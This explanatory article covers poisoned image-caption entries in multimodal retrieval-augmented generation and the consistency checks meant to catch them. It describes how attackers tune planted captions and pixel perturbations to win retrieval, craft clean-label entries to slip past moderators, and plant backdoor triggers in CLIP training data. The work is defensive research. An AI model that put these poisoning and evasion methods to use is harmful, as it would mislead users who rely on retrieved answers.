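# Cross-modal consistency checks against poisoned images in retrieval-augmented generation

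## How image-text retrieval works and how a planted entry changes an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI system looks up material in an external store before it answers a question, and bases its answer on what it finds. The technique dates from 2020 and at first handled only text, but many systems now store images too. Each entry in such a store pairs an image with a text, the stored caption, which may be an actual caption, alt text, a tag or a medical report. Outsiders can often add to the store, because the system takes in product listings written by sellers and photographs that volunteers upload to encyclopedias. Anyone who wants the system to give a particular wrong answer can plant an entry to produce it, known as a poisoned entry. Consistency checks are one defence. They compare an entry's image, its stored caption and the user's query, and flag the entry when these disagree.

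### One question, step by step

In an invented example, a tourist office runs an assistant that answers questions using a store of captioned photographs. A visitor asks, "What colour is the lantern room of the Port Ellery lighthouse?" The answer is red, and one photograph shows it, with the caption "Port Ellery lighthouse from the harbour wall".

Before the visitor asks a question, an encoder (a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding) processes every entry in the store. When the question arrives, the system embeds it too. A component called the retriever then computes a similarity score between the question and every entry, and returns the few entries that score highest. The generator, a model that can read both text and images, receives the question with those entries and writes the answer. If the system works as intended, the lighthouse photograph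 scores highest and the assistant answers "red".

Some systems filter the retrieved entries before generating an answer. In the pipeline that Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked in *MM-PoisonRAG*, the retriever picks five candidates, and another model scores each by the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the image is relevant to the question. Only the top one or two go to the generator. If only one entry goes through and it is planted, the generator has no other retrieved evidence. Ha and colleagues found that their targeted attack was weaker on a benchmark where two entries went through, because the generator often received a genuine entry along with the planted one.

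### Encoders and the cosine

The embeddings of a photograph and a sentence can be compared only because the two encoders were trained together. The best-known pair is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs gives N² possible image-text pairings, of which N are correct. Training raises the similarity of the N correct pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N, which is why it is called "contrastive". The team had first tried to predict the words of each caption. Switching to the easier task of picking which whole text belongs to which image made learning about four times as efficient. However, this task doesn't force the encoder to place two captions that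 differ in one word far apart unless both happen to be in the same batch, and this matters for any check built on CLIP.

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). What a score means depends on what is being compared. *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that CLIP scores between two texts fall in a different range from scores between a text and an image, so a threshold that suits one kind of comparison does not work for the other.

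### Four scoring rules

Let q, v and t be the embeddings of the query, the image and the caption. The simplest retrieval rule scores each entry by cos(q, v), which depends on the image and not the caption. Ha and colleagues attacked a system of this kind.

A second rule compares the query only with each image's text, cos(q, t). That text can be the stored caption, but many systems instead search over a generated caption, which is a description of the image written by a model. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks through the picture alone, treats search over generated captions and search over images as the two representative designs in practice.

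Other systems use both halves of the entry. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, assume a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cos(q, v) + (1 - \alpha)\cos(q, t), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The weights can also be learned in training, as in *UniIR* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its queries may contain an image as well as text, so the sum has four terms, one for each pairing of a query part with an entry part. Wei, Chen and colleagues also built the remaining option, a fused embedding, in which extra network layers mix image and text into a single vector before any comparison. With CLIP as the base model, the weighted sum placed the right entry among the top few results 48.9% of the time, against 43.3% for fusion. With BLIP, another image-text model, fusion did better, by 45.5% to 42.7%. A fused vector no longer keeps image and caption apart, so a defender's check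 has to embed each of them again separately.

The content of the entries can matter as much as the retrieval rule. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *mRAG*, using pictures as queries and questions from the InfoSeek benchmark. The right article was among the top five results for 77.8% of questions when the store held only images, 81.6% when it held images and article text, and 52.2% when the search used only generated captions. A small model wrote those captions, which may explain part of the drop.

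### What reaches the generator

The content a system searches can differ from the content it uses to answer. LangChain, which makes software for such systems, describes three designs in its post *Multi-Vector Retriever for RAG on tables, text, and images* (2023). The first embeds the images directly and passes the raw images to the generator. The second has a model summarise each image, searches the summaries and passes only text to the generator. The third also searches summaries, but passes the original image to the generator. Microsoft's Azure AI Search similarly lets customers have a language model describe each image when adding it to the store, embed the image directly, or do both. Microsoft recommends descriptions for diagrams and direct embeddings for images such as product photographs.

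Some evidence suggests that keeping the original images improves both retrieval and answers. Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using 40 questions they wrote about a company's earnings calls and slides. Embedding the slides directly, instead of summarising them first, improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 13 percentage points, and the answers were also more accurate. The two set-ups used different embedding models, so the gain may not come entirely from keeping the images.

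How an attacker can use a false caption depends on whether the generator receives stored captions or only images. Suppose someone attaches the caption "The lantern room of the Port Ellery lighthouse is green" to a photograph. A generator that receives the caption can copy the false claim into its answer. If the generator receives only images, the caption can at most help the photograph get retrieved, and the photograph itself must then mislead the generator.

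### The attacker's two tasks

In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define two conditions that an attack must meet. The retrieval condition requires the poisoned entry to score higher against the target query than the clean entries do. The generation condition requires the generator to produce the attacker's chosen answer when given the query and the poisoned entry.

A planted entry that meets only the generation condition can have almost no effect. Liu and colleagues planted entries with matching images and text that carried the false answer. In a store of 481,782 pairs, the retriever returned these entries for 1% of target queries when they were not tuned for retrieval and 97% when they were. However, each query included a picture, which makes it hard for an untuned image to come close to the query. Ha and colleagues used text-only questions and a different store, and an untuned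 but plausible entry ranked first 36% of the time.

Suppose the system searching the lighthouse store uses the weighted sum with α = 0.5. In this example, with invented scores, the genuine photograph scores 0.30 against the question and its caption scores 0.70, for a total of 0.50. The attacker uploads a picture of a bicycle with the caption about a green lantern room. The picture scores only 0.12, but the caption scores 0.92 because it repeats most of the question. The total is 0.52, so the bicycle ranks above the genuine photograph. If the system compared the query with the image alone, the bicycle would score far lower than the photograph.

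How much of an entry an outsider can write depends on the store. On shopping sites and in news archives the pictures may be under tight control while the text fields stay open, which is the case that interests Edemacu and Shokri. A system that writes its own captions turns this around, because whatever text the outsider supplies is thrown away. The published attacks divide accordingly:

| Study | What the outsider controls | What the query is compared with | What the generator receives |
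|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Image and caption of new entries | Image | Image and caption |
| Liu and colleagues | Image and caption of new entries | Image and caption combined | Image and caption |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Caption only, in new or existing entries | Weighted sum of image and caption | Image and caption |
| Liang and colleagues | Image only, in new entries | Generated caption, or image | Image only |

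An attacker who has the retriever's encoder can compute a perturbation, a small change to pixel values that moves the image's embedding towards the query while the picture looks much the same to a person. Keeping the encoder secret is a weak protection, because images that Ha and colleagues tuned against CLIP also worked against two other retrievers.

### Three comparisons

A defender can make three comparisons between an entry and a query: image with caption, caption with query, and image with query. Consistency checks are based on the premise that an attacker must make some part of the entry similar to the query to get it retrieved, and must put something false in it to mislead. An entry that meets both requirements should fail to match in at least one comparison, while an honest entry that answers the question should match in all three.

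Here is how four ways of planting "green" in the lighthouse store would fare, judged by what the image and the text actually depict and describe:

| Planted entry | Image with caption | Caption with query | Image with query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photograph, caption says the lantern room is green | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lighthouse photograph with the lantern room edited to green, caption about a fish market | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
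| Genuine photograph, caption says the lantern room is green | Agree except for one word | Agree | Agree |
| Photograph edited to green, caption says green | Agree | Agree | Agree |

A consistency check can easily catch the bicycle. It catches the genuine photograph with the false caption only if it is fine enough to detect a mismatch in colour. It can't catch the edited photograph with a matching caption, because the photograph and caption are false but agree with each other and with the question. Perturbed images are also harder to catch if the check relies on the encoder the attacker tuned against, because it may then score a bicycle as a lighthouse.

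An attacker may want a planted entry's image and text to match even when no automatic check compares them. Liu and colleagues distinguish dirty-label entries, whose image and text need not match, from clean-label entries, whose image appears to a person to fit the caption. They developed clean-label entries to get past human moderators, who would reject an obvious mismatch on a site such as Wikipedia.

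In some systems, not all three comparisons are useful. If the system generated the caption from the image, comparing them mostly tests the captioning model, and a poisoned image will tend to match its caption.

### Error rates, and when to run a check

A check gives each entry a score, and the operator chooses the threshold beyond which an entry counts as suspect. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned entries that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest entries that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Ha and colleagues set the threshold of an image-with-caption check so that it flagged 5% of honest entries. At that setting it caught none of their poisoned entries, while flagging entries at random at the same rate would have caught about 5% of them.

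Attack success rate is the share of targeted queries for which the attacker gets the intended result, and it depends on the stage at which it is measured. In one of Ha and colleagues' tests, the poisoned entry ranked first for 88.8% of queries, but the generator gave the attacker's answer for only 56.8%. Studies also use the same label for different measurements. Both Liu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues report a success rate "for generation". Liu and colleagues give the generator whatever the retriever returned, so their rate covers the whole process from retrieval to answer. Liang and colleagues give the generator the poisoned image directly and report the rate for the whole process separately, at 40% to 65% for stores of 30,000 entries. Edemacu and Shokri count a success whenever the answer appears word for word in the planted caption. With one pair of models, this gave 50% success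 although the retriever had returned the planted entry for only 40% of queries, which suggests that some of the matches were accidental.

An operator can check an entry when it is added or when it is retrieved. When an entry is added, there is no query yet, so the check can only compare the image with the caption. Each entry needs checking only once, but a false alarm can keep a clean entry out of the store permanently. At a 5% false positive rate, a store of 481,782 clean entries would lose about 24,000. At retrieval, all three comparisons are possible and only a handful of entries need checking, but every question has to wait for the check. A false alarm at this stage removes a clean entry from one answer but leaves it in the store.

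## Comparing the embeddings of an image and its caption

The simplest consistency check uses only an entry's image and its stored caption:

1. Embed the image, which gives v.
2. Embed the stored caption with the matching text encoder, which gives t.
3. Compute the similarity score cos(v, t).
4. Flag the entry if the score falls below a threshold γ.

The check takes little compute. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports a speed of about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, checking the store of 481,782 pairs that Liu and colleagues attacked would take about two hours.

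To choose γ, the operator checks a random sample of the store by hand, removes any mismatched pairs and scores the rest. The operator then sets γ so that an acceptable share of the good pairs score below it. Suppose the tourist office checks 200 of its photographs and finds that most score between 0.22 and 0.35, with ten below 0.22. Setting γ to 0.22 should then flag about 5% of legitimate entries, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 9%. The sample also has to resemble the store, because a threshold based on holiday photographs may not suit scanned leaflets.

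### Why matching pairs score so low

Under CLIP, a cosine similarity of 0.3 is normal for an image and its true caption, even though the scale goes up to 1. This corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees between the embeddings. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative score, and their scores generally ranged from about 0 to about 0.4.

One reason is the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions of the space they are supposed to share. Researchers usually measure the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, after scaling every embedding to length 1:

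$$\text{gap} = \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i \right\|$$

*Cross the Gap* (2025) measured a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding for CLIP on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. This gap limits the average cosine similarity of true pairs to about 0.66, however well the captions describe the pictures. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c have a squared distance of 2 − 2c. The average squared distance within the pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, so 2 − 2c must average at least 0.82², or about 0.67, which means c can average at most about 0.66.

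CLIP's training does little to close the gap because its loss depends on how scores compare within a batch, not on how high they are. The loss divides each cosine by a small number called the temperature and exponentiates the result. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.2 becomes a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. If a true pair scores 0.30 and unrelated pairs score 0.10, raising the true pair's score to 0.9 would therefore barely reduce the loss. The measurements in *Cross the Gap* fit this explanation. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 1 shrank the gap to 0.007, while fine-tuning at 0.01 left it at 0.88.

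The cause of the gap is less clear. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the start of training, when each untrained encoder puts all its outputs in its own narrow cone. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap emerges even when training starts without one.

Captions also leave things out, which lowers scores further. In examples from *AlignGPT* (2024), CLIP scores rose as the text covered more of the picture. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects an image contains, the lower its similarity to the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the label was about as similar to images of random noise as to the image itself. An accurate caption that names only one object in a crowded scene can therefore score very low.

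Since the scores depend on the size of the gap, a threshold set for one encoder doesn't carry over to another. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) compared a CLIP model with AlignCLIP, a variant designed to narrow the gap. Across five datasets, the average score for true pairs was 0.38 to 0.47 with CLIP and 0.62 to 0.67 with AlignCLIP. A threshold of 0.5 might work with AlignCLIP, but it would flag the average true pair with CLIP. An operator who changes encoders has to score the trusted sample again.

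### From cleaning training data to catching poison

Hessel and colleagues weren't thinking about attackers. They wanted to grade machine-written captions without needing human-written ones for comparison, and they found that CLIP's cosine agreed with human ratings better than the existing measures did. Their score rescales the cosine so that it roughly fills the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, t),\, 0)$$

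A CLIPScore of 0.75 is thus a cosine of 0.3, and anyone borrowing a threshold has to know which scale it is on.

In the same year, the non-profit group LAION used the cosine to build a training set from web pages. The group paired each image with its alt text and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3 (Schuhmann, 2021, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*). It chose this cutoff by trying different values and having people judge how well the texts fitted the images, though 0.28 and 0.29 also seemed fine in many cases. Of the 3,456 pairs it annotated from the finished dataset, only 3 had bad captions. This is good evidence about the pairs the filter kept, but it doesn't show how many good pairs the filter dropped. *Sieve* (2024) argues that such filters both keep bad pairs and drop good ones, because CLIP itself learned from noisy captions.

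*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He et al., 2023) uses the same kind of filter against deliberate poisoning. In its main example, the attacker wants an image search engine to return aeroplanes when people search for sheep, so they add pictures of aeroplanes with captions about sheep to the data used to fine-tune CLIP. With 125 such pairs, or 0.08% of the data, an aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 93.6% of sheep queries, compared with 20.0% for a clean model.

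The defence is to label a random sample by hand, use it to set a similarity threshold, and remove every pair that scores below the threshold before training. Yang and colleagues computed the scores with a different version of CLIP from the one under attack. They report cosine distance, which is 1 minus similarity. In terms of similarity, the clean pairs centred on 0.25 and the poisoned pairs on 0.15, and the threshold was 0.20. After filtering, aeroplanes appeared in the top ten for only 1.6% of sheep queries, and ordinary image search worked about as well as before (97.0% against 97.1%). Yang and colleagues don't report how many clean pairs they lost. LAION's cutoff of 0.3 would have removed more than half of the clean pairs.

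These results depend heavily on the kind of attack. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIPScore filter against 19 attacks on training data, with an average false positive rate of 4.55%. The filter removed more than 90% of the poisoned pairs in six attacks, including nearly all of those in the attack from Yang and colleagues. In ten others it removed less than 10%, not much better than removing pairs at random. It removed none of the pairs planted by Shadowcast, which keeps its images and texts plausibly matched. The filter's average removal rate across all 19 attacks was 36.5%.

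Poisoned entries in a retrieval database resemble the hard-to-detect cases more than the sheep and aeroplane example. To train an encoder to associate the word "sheep" with aeroplanes, an attacker has to supply mismatched pairs, which the filter can detect. In retrieval, the encoder is already trained, so the attacker doesn't need a mismatch. A planted image and its caption can agree on almost everything and still mislead the generator.

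The attacks also differ in how many poisoned entries they need. Yang and colleagues' attacker needed 125 pairs to get those results, whereas a single entry planted in a retrieval store can be enough to change an answer. Some of the stronger defences for training data can't detect a single entry in a store of half a million, because they look for patterns that many poisoned pairs share, such as a repeated phrase. Li and colleagues' own method, which works this way, removed 98.4% of poisoned pairs. But when they varied the share of poisoned pairs, it missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%.

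Finally, discarding honest pairs does more harm in a retrieval store than in a training set. A training set can usually lose 5% of its pairs because the model can learn the same thing from others, but a photograph discarded from a store may be the only one that shows the answer to a visitor's question.

### One false word

Here are three entries from the tourist office's store, with invented scores and the threshold of 0.22 from earlier:

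| Entry | Image | Stored caption | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Lighthouse with a red lantern room | "White lighthouse with a red lantern room" | 0.31 | Passes |
| Swapped image | Bicycle against a wall | "White lighthouse with a red lantern room" | 0.11 | Flagged |
| One false word | Lighthouse with a red lantern room | "White lighthouse with a green lantern room" | 0.29 | Passes |

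The check easily separates the bicycle from the rest. The third entry is the kind that Edemacu and Shokri plant. Its false colour lowers its score by only 0.02, so it stays well inside the range of genuine pairs. The office could raise the threshold to 0.30, but that would also flag about half of the photographs in its trusted sample.

In this example the encoder scores the true caption above the false one, and real encoders often do the same. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIP on 32,000 images from the FOIL dataset, in which each false caption has one noun phrase swapped for a plausible alternative, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. The test supplies both captions, but a defender has only the stored one and must decide whether a score of 0.29 indicates a false caption for an easy picture or a true caption for a difficult one.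 Accuracy at ranking two captions for the same picture is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy a defender can expect from a threshold, and probably a loose one.

Even the ranking gets worse when the false caption reuses the same words or contains a negation. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) found that CLIPScore and two similar measures struggled with captions that share most of their words but differ greatly in meaning. Newer encoders are better, though the weakness remains. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tested a range of current models, including three built on Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text. The embedding model turns the image and the caption into separate vectors, as CLIP does. The reranker reads the two together and outputs a score for the match, and the base model also reads them together.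 The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Test | Embedding model (8B) | Reranker (8B) | Base model (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes attached to the right objects | 48.6 | 76.7 | 53.3 |
| One object, attribute or relation replaced | 79.4 | 88.2 | 84.0 |
| Two objects or attributes swapped | 55.7 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
| Choosing a caption when some contain negation | 38.9 | 26.1 | 73.9 |

Only the swap test depends on word order. "A white plate and a black chair" and "a black plate and a white chair" contain the same words, and the embedding model often can't tell which one fits the picture. The reranker reads the image and caption together and does much better, which suggests that a model loses a lot of detail when it compresses each into a single vector. But the reranker barely beats guessing on the negation test. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language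 Models* (2026) reports that this test offers four captions per image, so guessing would score 25%. Song and colleagues attribute the reranker's low score to how developers fine-tune rerankers, since the base model scores 73.9%.

**Attributes.** In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on captions of increasing length. They wrote captions from labelled scenes, gave each one four false versions that differed only in their attributes, and checked whether the true caption scored highest. For three recent encoders (SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and the Qwen3 embedding model), each extra attribute lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 4.1 percentage points. A false colour should therefore be harder to detect in a caption with many true attributes than in a short one.

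**Negation.** A caption saying that a building has no step-free entrance, next to a photograph of the ramp, would be false and harmful, and CLIP is very poor at catching such captions. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites earlier results on VOC2007, a set of labelled photographs, where CLIP scored 82% on ordinary queries and 3% on negated ones. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP gets a negated object right exactly when it fails to recognise the object, as would happen if the caption left out the word "not". Yet in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" did move the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. Images with and without the object scored almost the same along that direction, so the cosine hardly changes in the way it should. A different comparison of the same embeddings might do better.

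There is less evidence on counts and positions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that models count small numbers of objects better than large ones, and handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right". Caption writers tend to give exact numbers only for a few objects and use phrases like "a group of" for more, so the models see few examples of larger numbers.

CLIP's training task accounts for much of this, since it rarely forces an encoder to attend to a single word. Negation is also rare in the data. *Know-Thy-Not* cites a count in which only 0.7% of LAION-400M captions contained a negation word. Better data would presumably help but may not be enough. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that one vector for the image and one for the text can't reliably handle basic matching, attributes, spatial relations and negation at once, and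 that the problem persists in larger CLIP and SigLIP models.

### Matching regions and concepts

If one score for the whole caption hides a false detail, an obvious repair is to compare smaller pieces. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) proposes a version that needs no retraining. It extracts the N nouns from a caption, scores each one against the image, and averages these scores with the score of the full sentence:

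$$\text{F-CLIPScore} = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(\text{sentence}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(\text{noun}_i)}{N + 1}$$

This is meant for captions that mention an object missing from the picture, and a false noun does get a low score of its own. But it makes the false lighthouse caption harder to detect. The nouns in the third caption, "lighthouse", "lantern" and "room", all match the picture, and the false word, "green", is an adjective, so it isn't scored separately. Three of the four terms in the average are therefore the same for the true and false captions, which shrinks the difference between their scores to a quarter of what it was.

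Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, go further and match individual regions of the image with individual concepts. Like RoCLIP, which changes how images and captions are paired during training, their method protects an encoder while it learns. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the caption and lists 25 visual features that the picture might show. For a dog in a park, these could include paws, fur and trees.
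2. The method keeps the five features that are most similar to the image.
3. Training aligns small patches of the image with these features.
4. A further training term pushes the encoder to pay less attention to patches that match none of the features.
5. Pairs whose patches match poorly overall count for less in training.

Ishmam and Thomas tested Semantic Shield on COCO with poisoned pairs that put captions about boats on pictures of dogs. Without a defence, the attacker's target appeared in the top ten results for 82.0% of test queries. Semantic Shield cut this to 2.5% and reduced ordinary image search performance by only about one percentage point. The defence also worked against backdoors, where the attacker hides a small patch or faint noise in the training images and later uses it to trigger a wrong result. For the visible patch, the attack's success rate fell from 95.4% to 1.6%.

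The region matching in step 3 would be the easiest part for a consistency check to borrow, but it wasn't always enough on its own. Matching alone brought the rate down to 6.0% when the attacker poisoned one class. But when the attacker poisoned two classes at once, it only lowered the rate for the dogs and boats from 99.6% to 85.5%. Adding the attention term and the weighting brought that rate down to 6.5%.

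These results may not carry over to a store with a false caption in it. Ishmam and Thomas tested swapped classes and hidden triggers, which are much cruder than one wrong colour. They also expect the method to do less well on charts and abstract text, which many stores contain, and they point out that an attacker could use the caption to target the language model that reads it. Step 2 is also a problem for a caption like the one about the green lantern room. It discards the 20 features that match the image least, so even if the language model listed "green lantern room", the method would probably drop the one feature that shows the caption is false.

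## Describing the image again and comparing the descriptions

A second family of checks compares captions instead of embeddings. A vision-language model describes the image without seeing the stored caption, and a text model compares this generated caption with the stored one. A wrong colour changes an embedding similarity score only slightly, but in a caption comparison it appears as a disagreement between two sentences, one describing a red lantern room and the other a green one.

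### One entry, step by step

Suppose someone adds a genuine photograph of the Port Ellery lighthouse to the tourist office's store, with the caption "White lighthouse with a green lantern room". The check runs as follows:

1. A captioning model receives the photograph without its stored caption and writes "a white lighthouse with a red lantern room above the sea".
2. A text model compares this sentence with the stored caption.
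3. The system flags the entry if the two disagree.

There are two common ways to do step 2. Text similarity embeds both captions with a sentence encoder and takes the cosine between them. An entailment model reads both captions together, assumes that they describe the same picture, and decides whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. Here is how the two might come out, with invented scores:

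| Entry | Generated caption | Text similarity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse photograph, true caption | "a white lighthouse with a red lantern room above the sea" | 0.90 | Supports |
| Bicycle photograph, lighthouse caption | "a bicycle leaning against a brick wall" | 0.07 | Contradicts |
| Lighthouse photograph, caption says green | "a white lighthouse with a red lantern room above the sea" | 0.85 | Contradicts |
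| Same entry, vaguer description | "a lighthouse on a rocky coast" | 0.61 | Neither |

Text similarity catches the bicycle but, like the embedding check, changes little when only one word is false. An entailment model can compare "red" with "green" directly.

The operator should flag only contradictions. Most honest captions include something the picture can't confirm, such as the name Port Ellery, so "neither" is a normal result. This rule lets the last entry through, because the captioner didn't mention the lantern room.

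### Selecting training data with generated captions

*Sieve* is the best-documented version of the text similarity check. Its purpose is to choose which image-text pairs from the web are good enough to train CLIP on. A captioning model writes up to eight captions per image, and a small sentence encoder compares each one with the alt text. The pair's score is the highest of these similarities:

$$\text{score} = \max_{j} \cos\big(S(g_j),\, S(t)\big)$$

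The generated captions are g₁, g₂ and so on, t is the alt text, and S is the sentence encoder. Because the check takes the maximum, an unpoisoned pair needs only one of the eight captions to resemble its alt text.

Before comparing two texts, *Sieve* strips phrases such as "a picture of" from both, because they distort the scores. "A picture of a cat" scored 0.52 against "A picture of a happy dog" and only 0.47 against "An animal". Without the phrases, the cat scored 0.39 against the dog and 0.57 against the animal.

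One example shows what the method gains over CLIP. A photograph of a living room had the alt text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand". CLIP gave the pair 0.30, a normal score for a true match. The captioner described a window and a couch, and the similarity between its caption and the alt text was only 0.12. CLIP gave a lower score, 0.23, to a correctly captioned photograph of an indoor pool. The living room pair is a bad example for training an encoder, but it might be a legitimate entry in a travel assistant's store, since captions often name things that no image can show.

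The evidence for *Sieve* is the average score, over 38 tests, of models trained on the data it selected. With a pool of 128 million pairs, models averaged 32.8% when the data was selected by CLIP score, 34.6% with *Sieve* and 35.4% with both. With 1.28 billion pairs, *Sieve* alone did slightly worse than CLIP (52.3% against 52.9%), but combining them was again best, at 54.6%. An operator could also run both checks, since they seem to make different mistakes.

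The choice of text encoder made a large difference. When CLIP's own text encoder compared the captions, the average fell to 25.9%, about the same as with no filtering. *Sieve* also did worse than CLIP's scores on tasks that involve reading text in images or recognising which country a photograph shows. Both weaknesses would matter to a tourist office with photographs of signs and places. None of these experiments included deliberately poisoned pairs.

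### Asking questions drawn from the caption

A captioner may not mention the lantern room. To make sure the model covers it, the defender can turn the stored caption into questions and have the model answer them from the image.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, short for Versatile Data Cleanser, built a check of this kind for the training data of image classifiers, where the text is a class label and not a caption. It has three stages:

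1. A language model writes four to six questions specific to the label. For "airplane", one might ask whether the object is designed to fly. The method adds two general questions, such as a request to describe the image.
2. A vision-language model answers all of them from the image.
3. The method compares each answer with the one the label implies, and flags the image if fewer than half of them agree.

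On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this check caught 99.91% of poisoned images and flagged 2.75% of clean ones. On 100 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, the rates were 99.94% and 1.55%. These attacks hide a trigger in a picture of one thing and label it as another, so the mismatches are obvious. When the classes were ten breeds of dog, the check caught slightly fewer poisoned images (98.68%) and flagged more clean ones (4.12%). Zhu and colleagues say their method isn't suitable for clean-label attacks.

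The check did much worse on free text. Li and colleagues ran it against the same 19 training-data attacks they used to test CLIPScore. On average, it caught 46.9% of poisoned pairs and flagged 23.0% of clean ones. It did worse than random flagging against Shadowcast, the attack that keeps images and texts plausibly matched, catching 14% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 23.4% of the clean pairs in the same data. Li and colleagues argue that any method that judges pairs one at a time will miss this kind of poison, because each pair looks fine by itself.

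The voting rule can also miss captions with one false word. Suppose the stored caption about the green lantern room leads to six questions, one of them about the colour. The model answers "red" to that question and agrees with the caption on the other five. The entry scores 5/6, or 0.83, and passes a threshold of 0.5. The operator could instead flag an entry after a single disagreement, but then the model's own mistakes would cause false alarms. If it answers 5% of questions wrongly, and the errors are independent, six questions would produce at least one false disagreement for 26% of clean entries. A more practical rule might be to ask a disputed question again in different words, or to put it to another model, before flagging the entry.

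### Drawing the image again

These checks all rely on the model that processes the image, but an attacker can perturb an image so that a captioner describes something that isn't there. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a check for this case. The captioner describes the image, a text-to-image model generates a new image from the description, and image encoders compare the new image with the original. If a perturbation makes the captioner describe a bicycle as a lighthouse, the new image will show a lighthouse, and the two images should have a low similarity score.

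Comparing two images also avoids the modality gap, but the attacker may have tuned the perturbation against the encoder used for the comparison. To make such an attack less likely to succeed, one version of the method picks the image-generation model and the encoders at random each time and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights.

Fares and colleagues tested this version on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would be right half the time. Across seven vision-language models, it classified 67% to 99% of images correctly. Using CLIP to compare the image with the generated caption was only 51% to 62% accurate on the same attacks. The weakest result was on MiniGPT-4, where several other defences did better and the best reached 85%. When the check used at least seven encoders, accuracy stayed above 98% even against an attacker who knew the whole defence, but that test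 covered only ten pairs of images and target images.

*MirrorCheck* protects captioners and classifiers from tampered inputs. It doesn't use the stored caption, so it can't detect that the genuine lighthouse photograph has a false one. The captioner would describe the lantern room as red, the new picture would show a red lantern room, and the entry would pass. The method better suits systems that discard outsiders' text and search over generated captions.

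### News photographs with false captions

Misinformation researchers have studied the same problem for years as "out-of-context" detection. Typically, a real photograph appears with a caption about a different event. The standard benchmark is NewsCLIPpings, from 2021. According to *E-FreeM2* (2025), it takes captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and replaces the original photograph with a similar one from an unrelated story. The usual test set has 7,264 pairs, split evenly between real and mismatched.

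General-purpose models do fairly well at spotting such pairs, but specialised systems do better. *EXCLAIM* (2025) compares several methods by accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 79.2% |
| SNIFFER, a specialised detector | 88.4% |
| EXCLAIM, which also retrieves evidence | 92.7% |

The mismatches are hard to detect because the image may not contain the information needed to check the caption. A photograph of a crowd outside a parliament fits captions about many different protests, and even a perfect description of it would neither support nor contradict most of them. This may be why retrieving evidence helps. Even EXCLAIM, which has the best of these results, would raise many false alarms in a large store. If its errors fell equally on matched and mismatched pairs, it would flag about 7% of legitimate entries.

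More recent work also covers captions with altered details, which are closer to the lighthouse example. In *MiD-VLM*, Prasad and Chakravarthi (2026) fine-tuned an open vision-language model on 3,500 image-caption pairs from a dataset called DGM4+. Some of the dataset's false captions describe a different event from the one in the photograph, while others keep the main event and change a descriptive detail. Fine-tuning took about six minutes, and the model then classified 96.13% of the validation pairs correctly. HAMMER, an older detector built for local edits to faces and text, had scored 19.10% on the dataset.

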